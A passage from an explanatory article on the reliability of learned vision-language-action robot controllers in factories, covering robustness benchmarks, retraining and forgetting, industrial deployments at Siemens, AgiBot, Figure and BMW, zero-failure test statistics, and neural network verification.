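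Siemens' marketing was more positive. In April 2026, a month before the study appeared, *Making AI real* (Neike, 2026) presented packaging at the Erlangen factory as an example of automating new tasks "with high ROI" (return on investment). Cedrik Neike runs Siemens' Digital Industries business. His slide may refer to the same cell, but it doesn't identify the cell or give any figures.

A different robot did meet its targets in Erlangen that spring. Siemens (2026) reports that a wheeled humanoid from the British company Humanoid moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours, with success rates above 90 percent. Containers are much easier to grip than transparent bags, which probably explains part of the difference, but the robot and its software also differed. The target was also modest by factory standards, since a 90 percent success rate at 60 moves an hour would mean six failures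 every hour.

Siemens is still working on robots that can handle messy packaging. In November 2026 it was developing one for the Erlangen electronics factory that opens cartons of incoming goods and takes out reels of components, according to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*.

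## What a small change to the task costs

Unlike the team in Erlangen, researchers who work in simulation can change one condition at a time and run thousands of attempts. Many such tests of VLAs build on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a moka pot on a stove. Leading models succeed in more than 95 percent of attempts at its standard tasks. This score is of little use to a plant that expects changes, because the models are tested on the same tasks they were trained on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that only the objects' starting positions differ between training and testing, by amounts too small to notice.

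### One condition at a time

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the LIBERO tasks but varied seven conditions separately, in 10,030 versions. They tested ten models, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor of OpenVLA. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six newer models, including π0.5, on the same versions. This benchmark is entirely simulated and contains no factory tasks; "Industrial" refers to the companies that released some of the models.

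The table gives success rates in percent. On the unchanged tasks, π0, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 all score between 94 and 98.

| Changed condition | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after varied training | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 70.6 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 75.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 86.0 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 96.8 |
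| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 95.8 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 86.5 |

Changes in lighting, a frequent complaint about older factory vision systems, reduce performance fairly little here. Changing the arm's starting pose reduces the performance of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT the most. The starting pose hardly matters in a conventional program, because `MoveL` ends at the stored coordinate wherever the arm begins. An integrator can mostly avoid the problem by sending the arm to the same home position before each attempt.

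Camera changes are harder to avoid, since people knock cameras and replace them. Some changes in the test turn the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, which is roughly what a knock might do. Others double its distance or move it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, which amounts to a new installation. The averages combine all of these, so they probably overstate the effect of a knock. A camera on the robot's wrist helps because its view stays the same when somebody shifts the other camera. In a separate comparison by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7 percent of attempts after camera changes when it had a wrist camera and in 16.8 percent when it didn't.

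A real changeover may alter the part, the tray and the lighting on the same day. In tests of OpenVLA-OFT, two changes together reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict.

### Memorised motions

Zhou and colleagues examined how the robot fails. In one task, it has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper moved to where the bottle usually stood and closed on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made nearly the same motion as with the original instruction.

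They conclude that the models largely recall motions from training. But the models do use their cameras, because success fell to almost zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every image. The network may recognise the scene and then produce the motion that went with it in training, which would explain both findings. If the bottle always stands in about the same place, the network can learn the task without learning to locate the bottle.

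OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object had moved by more than 0.2 units, and π0.5 at roughly 0.4. The simulator normally measures in metres, so 0.2 units is probably 20 cm, which is forty times the shift of a fixture 5 mm out of place. These results therefore don't show that such a small shift would defeat the policies. The more useful lesson for a plant is that the training episodes should cover the positions it expects.

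Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions and continued training OpenVLA-OFT on them. This nearly solved the camera problem but did little for the starting pose, as the table shows. A simulator can produce such runs automatically, but in a factory a person may have to record them.

Newer models are also much less fragile. π0.5 handles unfamiliar starting poses far better than π0. *ΔWAM* (October 2026), which describes a model that also learns how scenes change over time, reports 87.8 percent across all seven conditions and 96.2 percent for starting poses. The model still has trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects.

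A buyer can't identify the sturdier models from standard scores. The six models that Wang and colleagues tested were within 1.6 points of each other on the unchanged tasks, but 14.6 points apart on average under the six changes that don't involve language. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest standard score but came fifth under those changes. Wang and colleagues consider only three of their six runs strictly comparable, but those three show the same 14.6-point gap.

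### One word in the instruction

Changing an instruction can have no effect or a very large one. Random letters make no difference in the salad-dressing task, possibly because the scene alone is enough to determine what the model does. Where the model depends on the instruction, a single word can greatly change its success rate. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in every attempt when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2 percent of attempts when told to "switch on the hot plate". For π0, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 points.

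Watts and Cui searched through hundreds of pairs of phrasings without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The stove result is not due to chance, because each phrase had 50 attempts.

In most robot cells, the instruction would be a fixed line of text that nobody rewords during a shift, so a plant is less exposed to this problem than a household. But if the text specifies which product to handle, editing it amounts to changing the controller, and even a change in capitalization is a reason to retest.

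### Industrial parts on a real robot

Real industrial tests of changed conditions are much smaller. In *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on 100 episodes for each of three pick-and-place tasks, which took 10 hours of training. Without fine-tuning, no model they tried completed a single grasp. With it, π0 picked up 40 to 60 percent of the objects, depending on the task, and succeeded in 40 to 50 percent of the precise placements.

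Hiding 30 percent of the pixels in either camera's image cut placement success to between 20 and 30 percent. Shaking the head camera had little effect on picking but reduced placement success to the same range. Each condition had only 10 trials, so one attempt changes the success rate by 10 percentage points, and the individual differences are weak evidence.

π0's placement error is more informative. It put objects down an average of 2.2 cm and 12.4 degrees from the target. With an error that large, the part in the housing cell would miss its fixture even if nothing in the cell had been moved. Li and colleagues mention a more specialised camera-guided system that aligned a screwdriver with a screw to within about 1 mm.

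### A four-pin connector joins the line

Suppose a cell plugs three types of connector into housings, and the plant adds a four-pin version of its six-pin connector. This small change could make the task harder. *ContactDP* (2026), which describes a single policy for three connectors, reports that a four-pin version was the hardest of the three because it is smaller and has tighter tolerances.

The comparison below takes 100 episodes and 10 hours of training from Li and colleagues. All its other figures are assumptions:

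- An engineer needs eight hours at the stopped cell to program and tune the new insertion.
- Recording an episode takes two minutes, including putting the parts back, which is close to the pace at Erlangen.
- An insertion takes 20 seconds. A full test has 300 insertions and a spot check has 20.
- A stopped hour costs €600, of which €500 is lost production and €100 is the engineer's time.

| Work | Programmed cell | Learned controller |
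|---|---|---|
| Programming, or recording episodes | 8.0 h | 3.3 h |
| Training | None | 10 h, while the cell keeps running |
| Full test of the new connector | 1.7 h | 1.7 h |
| Checks of the three old connectors | 0.3 h (spot checks) | 5.0 h (full tests) |
| Time stopped | 10.0 h | 10.0 h |
| Cost of the stop | €6,000 | €6,000 |

The totals are equal only because of the numbers assumed here. The learned controller saves almost five hours of programming, but re-validation takes that much longer because the integrator has to test the old connectors again in full. If their earlier test results still applied, the changeover would stop the cell for only 5.3 hours. With ten old connectors instead of three, testing them would take almost 17 hours, compared with about one hour of spot checks in the programmed cell.

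The amount of data needed is uncertain too. *Learning to Leverage Compliance* (2026) used 40 demonstrations for each of its insertion tasks, plus corrections during training. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues, 2026) used up to 300 and reached a success rate of just over 90 percent on five connector shapes. At two minutes per demonstration, recording would take between 1.3 and 10 hours. If the policy then fails its test, the plant has to pay for another round. The plant could save some production time by recording on a duplicate cell, or by inspecting the old connectors during normal production and counting those insertions as tests.

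The eight hours of programming are at least as uncertain. If the new connector needs only new coordinates and a lower force limit, an hour may be enough. If its position varies or its cable bends, the programmer has to combine camera and force measurements, and Kernbach and colleagues say programming a robot to do this adaptably remains difficult. The plant may also have to wait for the integrator, as manufacturers told the MIT interviewers in 2020. By this comparison, a learned controller can be a worse choice than programming for a simple change but a much better one for a difficult change.

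### Why the old connectors need testing again

As with the moved fixture, fine-tuning for the new connector changes weights that the controller uses to insert the old ones. If the new episodes show only the four-pin connector, the calculation doesn't measure how much worse the controller is getting at inserting the six-pin connector. Researchers call this loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

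Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting in π0.5 on real robot arms. They recorded 500 episodes for each of five single-arm tasks and scored the robot from 0 to 100, with credit for partly completed work. Models fine-tuned on a single task averaged 86.9. A model that learned the five tasks one after another averaged 31.4 at the end. It scored 85 on the last task, 20 on the first and zero on the second.

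When Zhu and colleagues mixed stored episodes from earlier tasks into each new round of training, a simple remedy called experience replay, the average rose to 97.2. Further tests suggested that keeping 2 percent of the old episodes was enough to prevent forgetting on average. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) similarly reports that, in simulation, large pretrained models forgot much less than small ones when a little old data was available, though they still forgot heavily without any. A few steps of further training often restored the lost skills.

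So forgetting is largely preventable if somebody has kept the old recordings and the operator can get them from the integrator. The retrained model still needs testing, though. In *RECALL* (2026), the success rate on tasks the model was supposed to retain was 56.4 percent after training on new data alone. Replay raised it to 95.6 percent, which is still low for production. Averages can also hide a bad result. When Zhu and colleagues trained one model on all five tasks at once, it averaged 82.6 but scored only 33.3 on the third task, compared with 100 for a model trained on that task alone. And experiments of this size are too small to detect a fall from 99.9 to 99 percent.

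A more cautious design uses LoRA to train a separate set of added weights for each connector, and the cell loads the set for the connector in use. The network for the six-pin connector is then exactly the one that passed its test, so that test result still applies as long as the cell loads the right set and the surroundings haven't changed. A separate small policy for each connector has the same effect. Either way, the changeover in the example would drop to about 5.3 hours, but training on one connector would help less with the others.

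### Faster ways to adapt

The example assumes that the robot learns only by imitation, but with reinforcement learning it can also learn from its own attempts. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a Berkeley system that combines the two. A person first records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while a second network uses the camera images to classify each attempt as a success or a failure. When the robot goes wrong, the person takes over with a hand-held controller, and the system also learns from the correction.

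HIL-SERL needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the robot for most tasks, and six for fitting a timing belt. It succeeded in all 100 test attempts at almost every task, including inserting a memory card into a motherboard and plugging in a USB connector. Policies trained by imitation with a similar amount of human help had an average success rate of 49.7 percent and were slower. These are the developers' own laboratory results, and 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a 99 percent success rate from 99.9 percent.

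The design also handles a moved fixture. The policy receives the gripper's position relative to where it started, and Luo and colleagues varied that starting position throughout training, so a shifted target gives the policy much the same input as a different starting position. In one demonstration, the robot inserted the memory card while somebody moved the motherboard.

Later research aims to speed up this kind of learning. *Learning to Absorb Corrections* (2026) tested a method on five insertion and cable tasks. After 20,000 training steps, its success rate averaged 66 percent, compared with 48 percent for the strongest alternative at that stage. Its final success rates ranged from 70 to 99 percent. The robot also found the socket again after someone moved the board. A plant would still need the longer training, because a 66 percent success rate is too low for a production line.

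Another approach avoids retraining for the new part. *InsertAnything* (2026) describes a policy trained in simulation on standard pegs and holes. Without fine-tuning, it succeeded in 59 of 60 insertions of three real connectors from electric-vehicle battery circuits, none of which were in its training. This is probably the best answer to the worked example, because it requires no new recording or training. The weights also stay the same, so the tests of the old connectors remain valid. A plant would still have to test the new connector far more than 20 times.

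Rewording the instruction can also improve a robot's performance without changing its network. Watts and Cui used a language model to turn test results into 10 to 20 rules for wording instructions, and a second model rewrote each instruction under those rules before the robot started. On tasks familiar to π0.5, the success rate rose from 93.6 to 97.8 percent. The rules improve how a robot performs motions it already knows, so they can't add a skill it lacks, such as insertion.

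Plants can also reduce how much they retrain by using learned control only for the steps that vary. Kim and colleagues did this on their motor line and needed less than 20 minutes of real-world data per task. A new cable there need not affect the pre-taught motions for the other steps.

### AgiBot and Longcheer

In late 2025 the Chinese robot maker AgiBot announced a factory pilot of reinforcement learning with Longcheer, which makes tablets and other devices for electronics brands. AgiBot's chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, is the lead author of the HIL-SERL paper. According to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), the company claims that its robots learned new skills in tens of minutes, completed every task over extended operation, and needed only fast retraining and minor hardware adjustments when the product changed. The article gives no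 number of trials and no independent measurement.

By April 2026 the robots were loading tablets into and out of test stations on a production line in Nanchang. AgiBot (2026) reports a success rate above 99 percent, about 3,000 tablets per shift and less than 4 percent of time lost to stoppages. Connecting the robots to the line took 36 hours, but the whole project took four months, according to Longcheer's head of robotics. The deployment is evidence that a customer accepted such a system for production, though the task is easier than packing transparent bags or fitting flexible cables.

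The published figures don't entirely agree. ZDNet Korea gave the success rate that month as more than 99.9 percent, which would mean about three failures a shift instead of 30. The April release reports over 140 hours of cumulative continuous operation, while a July release, AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils Four New Products at WAIC 2026* (2026), reports more than 64. The April release also promises faster changeovers between tablet models but doesn't say how long one took or whether anyone retested the old models.

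## How many trials it takes to show that a robot is reliable

A customer can find out whether AgiBot's tablet line succeeds 99 percent or 99.9 percent of the time by running the robots and counting the failures, without understanding the network. For a controller that nobody can read, such testing is the main alternative to proof, and fairly simple statistics determine how long the test has to last.

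### Counting clean trials

Suppose the robot in the housing cell fails each attempt with the same unknown probability p, and no attempt affects the next. The probability that it completes n attempts without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely, so such a run is evidence that p is small. Engineers often work at 95 percent confidence, which means they reject every value of p that would produce the clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

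p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Solving the same equation for n shows that a plant needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) clean trials, rounded up.

| Success rate to show | Clean trials needed | Duration at one cycle a minute | Failures per eight-hour shift at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 29 minutes | 48 |
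| 99% | 299 | 5 hours | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 50 hours | 0.48 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 499 hours | 0.05 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 4,993 hours | 0.005 |

An operator who accepts a robot after five hours without a failure therefore knows only that it will probably fail no more than about five times a shift. Fifty hours is a long test for a laboratory but not for a factory. AgiBot's line handles about 3,000 tablets a shift, so one shift without a failure would be enough to show a success rate of at least 99.9 percent under that day's conditions.

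The 95 percent is the test's minimum chance of rejecting a robot that fails more than 1 percent of the time. A robot that fails only slightly more often than that still passes the 299-trial test almost one time in 20. If the supplier may start over after each failure without changing anything, the robot will pass eventually, so the plant has to set the number of trials in advance and count every attempt.

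A good robot can also fail this test. One that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. If the plant allows one failure, it needs 473 trials to show 99 percent reliability, and the same robot then has a 92 percent chance of passing.

Most published tests of learned controllers are much shorter. *Physical AI* calculates that the failure rate could be as high as 13.9 percent after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8 percent after 50. HIL-SERL's perfect scores over 100 attempts rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses 10 episodes per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 19 percentage points either way when a policy succeeds 90 percent of the time. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. On the Neuromeka motor line, 2 failures in 324 operations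 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.9 percent, so the run supports a claim of about 98 percent success rather than the observed 99.4 percent.

Simulation can replace some of the real trials, but perhaps not many. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to supplement a few real trials with many simulated ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), one method that pairs real and simulated trials reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the two agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated. Even if the same reduction applied to a test for 99.9 percent reliability, the test would still need more than 2,200 real trials.

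### When the count no longer applies

The bound of 3/n applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose all 2,995 housings in the test came from one supplier, and a second supplier later provides a fifth of the housings in a darker plastic. If the robot fails on 5 percent of the dark housings, its overall failure rate is at least 1 percent, ten times the bound. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) makes the same point about road vehicles, that tests favouring some situations over others can lead to wrong conclusions about safety.

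Repeating trials with the same few parts causes a similar problem. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects, not attempts. If testers send the same ten housings through the cell 300 times each, the 3,000 trials give a sample of only ten. By the same formula, the robot could still have trouble with up to 26 percent of the housings it will handle.

Trials can also depend on each other. *Physical AI* mentions shared setups, shared staff and continuous operation as causes. Kim and colleagues report that both failures on the motor line had the same cause: the software registered the cable as fully inserted too early, and the cable came loose during later handling. Fifty hours of trials in one week cover only that week's daylight, perhaps one batch of parts, and one state of gripper wear. Ten five-hour sessions spread over two months would probably be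 more informative for the same number of trials.

After retraining, the plant has to start counting trials from zero again, as with the old connectors in the changeover example. Conformal calibration, which derives a bound from held-out test scores, depends on similar assumptions about conditions and the model.

A plant can keep counting successes and failures after the robot enters production. *ROBOGATE* (2026) proposes tracking the success rate over the last 100 cycles, with a warning when it drops by 5 percent and a critical alarm at 10 percent. This would catch a badly misaligned camera within an hour or two. It would rarely catch a drop from 99.9 to 99 percent, because the window would then contain one failure on average, and it takes about five to trigger the warning. A window of 1,000 cycles would make that drop much easier to detect, but would take almost 17 hours to fill at one cycle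 a minute.

### Thirteen thousand connector insertions

Learned controllers went through thousands of real trials well before VLAs became common. In *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2021), Luo, Sushkov and colleagues at Google X and DeepMind report 13,069 successes in 13,096 insertions, or 99.8 percent.

The robot plugged three connectors into sockets on a test board from NIST, the US standards institute. It learned in much the same way as with HIL-SERL, and about ten human corrections were enough. For each connector, the team trained separate policies on three sets of inputs, which makes nine policies in all:

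| Inputs to the policy | Waterproof connector | USB | D-sub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's position and speed | 0 failures in 1,966 | 4 in 1,984 | 0 in 1,799 |
| Position, speed and contact force | 0 in 1,463 | 19 in 1,449 | 0 in 2,192 |
| Position, speed, force and wrist camera | 0 in 653 | 0 in 802 | 0 in 788 |

These failures add up to 23, whereas the published total implies 27. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions.

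The 99.8 percent is an average over nine controllers, and a plant would install only one of them. The most trials any single policy completed without a failure was 2,192, fewer than the 2,995 needed to show 99.9 percent reliability. The USB policy with force sensing failed 1.3 percent of the time, which would be about six failures in an eight-hour shift at one cycle a minute. Luo and colleagues mainly blame a loose metal part inside the USB socket, which shifted when the plug pressed hard on it.

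Only the policies in the bottom row are visuomotor, meaning that they used a camera. They never failed, but they account for just 2,243 of the trials. The team also tested the other six policies, without retraining, with the socket moved to a new place and turned by 45 degrees, and they succeeded in all but 14 of 4,578 attempts. In a harder test of the camera policies, a person moved the board by hand during the insertion, and the robot still succeeded in over 95 percent of 50 attempts.

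The task was narrow because the robot already held the connector and had only to complete the last part of the motion, within 10 seconds. Results on other objects varied widely. A policy that plugged an HDMI connector into a moving socket succeeded in all 1,637 attempts and took 1.09 seconds on average, compared with 1.04 seconds for two people. A policy that put a metal key into a lock by touch alone succeeded in 87 to 92 of 100 attempts, depending on how far from the keyhole it could start.

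Luo and colleagues also paid two independent robotics firms to solve the connector tasks with standard tools. The firms' robots pressed the plug lightly against the board and moved it in a spiral until it dropped into the socket. This worked too, but it tolerated less misalignment and needed tuning for each connector. The firms' protocol had only ten attempts at each offset, which is too few to tell which approach is more reliable at the level of 99.9 percent.

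The study is now mainly of historical interest. It used small networks that each handled one connector, and the researchers found their camera system sensitive to lighting, backgrounds and distractions. They called for a much larger test to verify a success rate of 99.999 percent, which would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. But the study showed that, five years ago, a learned controller could already be very reliable at a narrow job. Later research has kept the learned part narrow. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which concerns industrial connectors with tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 mm, steps written in advance handle the approach and rough alignment, and the robot learns only the insertion. Another written step returns the robot to its starting position after each attempt. Such automatic resets would also make a test of several thousand trials much cheaper.

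### Figure's robots at BMW

The American company Figure has published a much longer record from a working factory. In 2025 its humanoid robot Figure 02 loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot had to place each part to within 5 mm, and conventional robots then welded the parts together. All the performance figures below are the company's own, from *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*.

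| Measure | Requirement or target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | None given | More than 1,250 hours |
| Parts loaded | None given | More than 90,000 |
| Cycle time | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | Not given |
| Cycles with all three parts placed correctly | Over 99% per shift | Not given |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | Zero per shift | Not given |

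At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took about 30,000 cycles. If every cycle had succeeded, the failure rate would be below 0.01 percent, which would be much stronger evidence than the connector study. If the robot had only just met its target of 99 percent, about 300 cycles would have failed, or two or three in each 10-hour shift. The published numbers fit both cases. Figure mentions that it logged interventions, so it presumably knows how many cycles failed.

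Thirty thousand cycles of 84 seconds would take 700 hours, not 1,250. The robot may have spent the remaining time waiting for the line or been slower than required. It also had some mechanical breakdowns, most often in the forearm, which no testing of the network would have revealed. Figure doesn't say in its account how much of the robot's behaviour was learned, so a good result would be only partial evidence for learned control.

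Figure and BMW gave different accounts of an earlier stage of the project, which is another reason to want a customer's numbers. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked there at a time, and that it had practised outside production hours until some point in March. It then moved to live production with the same limited task.

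BMW has since confirmed part of the record. Torka's 2026 press release, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, states that Figure 02 supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months. It gives no success rate or number of interventions either. BMW invited Figure back, which suggests that the pilot went well enough to continue, though a carmaker may also continue a pilot to learn from it.

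The new project at Spartanburg uses a different robot, Figure 03, to take unsorted parts out of containers and arrange them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. A VLA called Helix 02 controls the whole body, according to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, which describes the work as a first demonstration and gives no performance data. The 30,000 earlier cycles are very weak evidence about how often this robot will fail, because the body and the task are new and the network probably is too.

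### Blind comparisons at Toyota

A plant choosing between two controllers, such as the current version and the supplier's update, may need more trials than people expect. *Physical AI* estimates that a test needs about 356 independent trials per controller to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent. The people who run the test can also bias it, for example by placing the housing more carefully when the controller they prefer is running.

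*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a procedure that reduces such bias. The institute wanted to know whether a policy learns a task better if it has first trained on many others. It trained visuomotor policies on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations, fine-tuned them on single tasks, and compared them with policies that had seen only the task in question. Each comparison on real robots worked as follows:

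1. The evaluator receives a picture of the starting scene, laid over the live camera image, and moves the objects until the two match.
2. The robot attempts the task under one of the policies. The evaluator doesn't know which.
3. The evaluator restores the scene and repeats it with each remaining policy, in random order.
4. The evaluator then moves on to a new scene, up to 50 for each task and condition.

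Because the order is random, a change in the daylight is unlikely to favour one policy. The full study consisted of 1,800 real attempts and over 47,000 simulated ones. On average, the fine-tuned policies did better than the policies trained on one task, and could match their performance with three to five times less data. The fine-tuned policies' advantage was larger when conditions differed from those in training.

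The fine-tuned policy did badly on at least one task despite its better average. It turned a simulated cup upside down in only 33.5 percent of attempts, well below the success rate of the policy trained on that task alone. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting pose. A plant that updates its controller because the new version is better on average should still test that version on its own task.

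The institute chose difficult tasks, aiming for success rates around 50 percent, where differences between policies are easy to see. The study did not test industrial reliability, which would take far more than 50 attempts per task. Even 50 successes out of 50 would show only that the success rate is at least about 94 percent.

Mistakes in human scoring also limit what a test can show. A separate group rechecked about 27 percent of the real attempts and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31 percent of those. That matters little when a policy fails half the time, but in a test meant to show 99 percent success, scoring errors could outnumber failures. Factories can often avoid this problem by measuring the product. On the motor line, each soldered cable had to hold a 2.5 kg load for a minute and was then tested electrically.

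The results also apply only to the networks tested. Training is partly random, so a second run on the same data would produce different weights and possibly a different success rate. The institute didn't measure this variation because doing so would have been very expensive. A plant therefore needs to test a retrained controller separately, even if nobody has changed the training data.

The institute warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) follows the institute's rules for reporting uncertainty. Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of trials a comparison needs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test that also uses measures other than success or failure. Sequential tests can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which according to *Physical AI* has saved up to 32 percent of trials. A plant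 could use the same blind procedure to compare a learned controller with a programmed one, which the Siemens packaging study did not do.

### Accepting a controller on its record

Factories already rely on many components that their staff can't inspect. A technician who replaces a sealed relay can't check its contacts and trusts the manufacturer's tests. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes tests that allow no failures as a well-established technique, typically in mechanical and electrical engineering. Accepting a relay on its record but refusing a neural network with an equally good record can look like a double standard.

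A network is even easier to test than a relay in one way, because copies with the same weights are identical, while relays from the same batch differ slightly. Ten similar cells running copies of it could pool their results and collect 2,995 trials in about five hours, although differences in their cameras, lighting and parts would make the combined record less reliable.

The comparison with a relay is weaker for operating conditions. A relay's life depends mostly on a few quantities, such as current and temperature, and the manufacturer can state the range in which its figures hold. A visuomotor policy responds to whole camera images, and nobody can list in advance every feature that matters. If the plant repaints a wall behind the cell, the policy may end up running outside the tested range without anyone noticing. Relays also tend to wear out one at a time, while a policy that misjudges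 a new batch of housings may fail on most of the batch.

Knowing how a system works can reduce the testing it needs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, combines a test record with the confidence engineers had beforehand, for instance from simulation or from verifying the safety subsystems, and makes pessimistic assumptions about everything else. Applied to a robot cell, the method gives a rough estimate of how many trials inspection can save. If engineers are 90 percent sure before the test that the robot fails at most once in 10,000 cycles, they need 830 trials without a failure to be 95 percent sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. If they start out only 50 percent sure, they need 3,270.

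An engineer who can read a program and check each step may have good reason to start out 90 percent confident that the controller is reliable. For an opaque policy, even 50 percent may be too high. With these invented but plausible numbers, being able to inspect the controller saves about 2,440 trials, or 41 hours at one cycle a minute. Many plants could spend that time once, but a plant that changes its product every month might not be able to spend it after every change.

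A record of this kind is impractical for safety functions. To confirm the calculated failure rate of the Siemens emergency-stop chain by testing a single chain, engineers would have to run it for about 408 million hours, or over 46,000 years, without a dangerous failure. They calculate the rate from data on the components and how those components are connected, so they need to know how the system works.

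When a failure means only a dropped part or a short stoppage, a long record of trials should be enough for an operator who can't inspect the policy. The trials should use the plant's own parts, lighting and cameras, and the supplier should report every failure and intervention. Plants can build this record in stages. Just Auto's *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany* describes how BMW planned to introduce a humanoid from the technology company Hexagon in Leipzig: a theoretical evaluation, laboratory tests, a test deployment in December 2025, another from April 2026, and a pilot phase from that summer.

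The record is more useful if the plant also prepares for failures that the tests missed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues, partly from experience with self-driving cars, that reliability in rare situations requires mechanisms around the policy besides a better model or more data, such as a way to detect when the policy is about to fail. The operator should also have the right to refuse updates, since each new version needs a new test, and the purchase contract should specify who pays for those 50 hours.

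## An attempt to bound what a camera-driven policy can do

A run of 2,995 trials without a failure covers only the situations that came up in those trials. Formal verification aims to cover every situation in a stated set, including untested ones. Researchers have verified small neural networks that read a few sensors. For policies that work from camera images, they have so far proved properties only of parts of the system or of a stand-in for it.

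### The query and why it is hard

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set P of inputs the network may receive, and a set Q of outputs it must never give. It checks whether any input in P produces an output in Q. If it finds one, the engineer has a counterexample to study. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the network safe in that one respect.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and advises whether to turn. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

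Each of these networks has 300 ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x), leaving a positive number unchanged and turning a negative one into zero. If we fixed which of these two cases applies at every ReLU, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could answer the query quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

The query is NP-complete, so a method that answered it quickly for every network would also quickly solve a large class of hard problems. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating logic puzzles into networks. For instance, the condition "a or b or c" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which equals 1 if at least one of the variables is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A network can combine many such conditions, and determining whether its output can reach the value for "all conditions met" settles whether the puzzle has a solution.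 Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof. They also showed that the query remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

These results concern the worst case. In practice, Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLUs, and verifiers have improved since. In an annual competition, each verifier receives a network, a query and a time limit. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The problems now include image classifiers, where a typical query asks whether the label can change when every pixel of one picture varies slightly. The organisers' paper, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still calls neural network verification an open problem.

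Robot policies are harder to verify than most of these networks. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with simple units such as ReLUs. Research on verifying transformers, the type of network that VLAs use, is at an early stage. Some researchers therefore verify only a small safety network, not the policy itself.

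### No formula leads from the scene to the pixels

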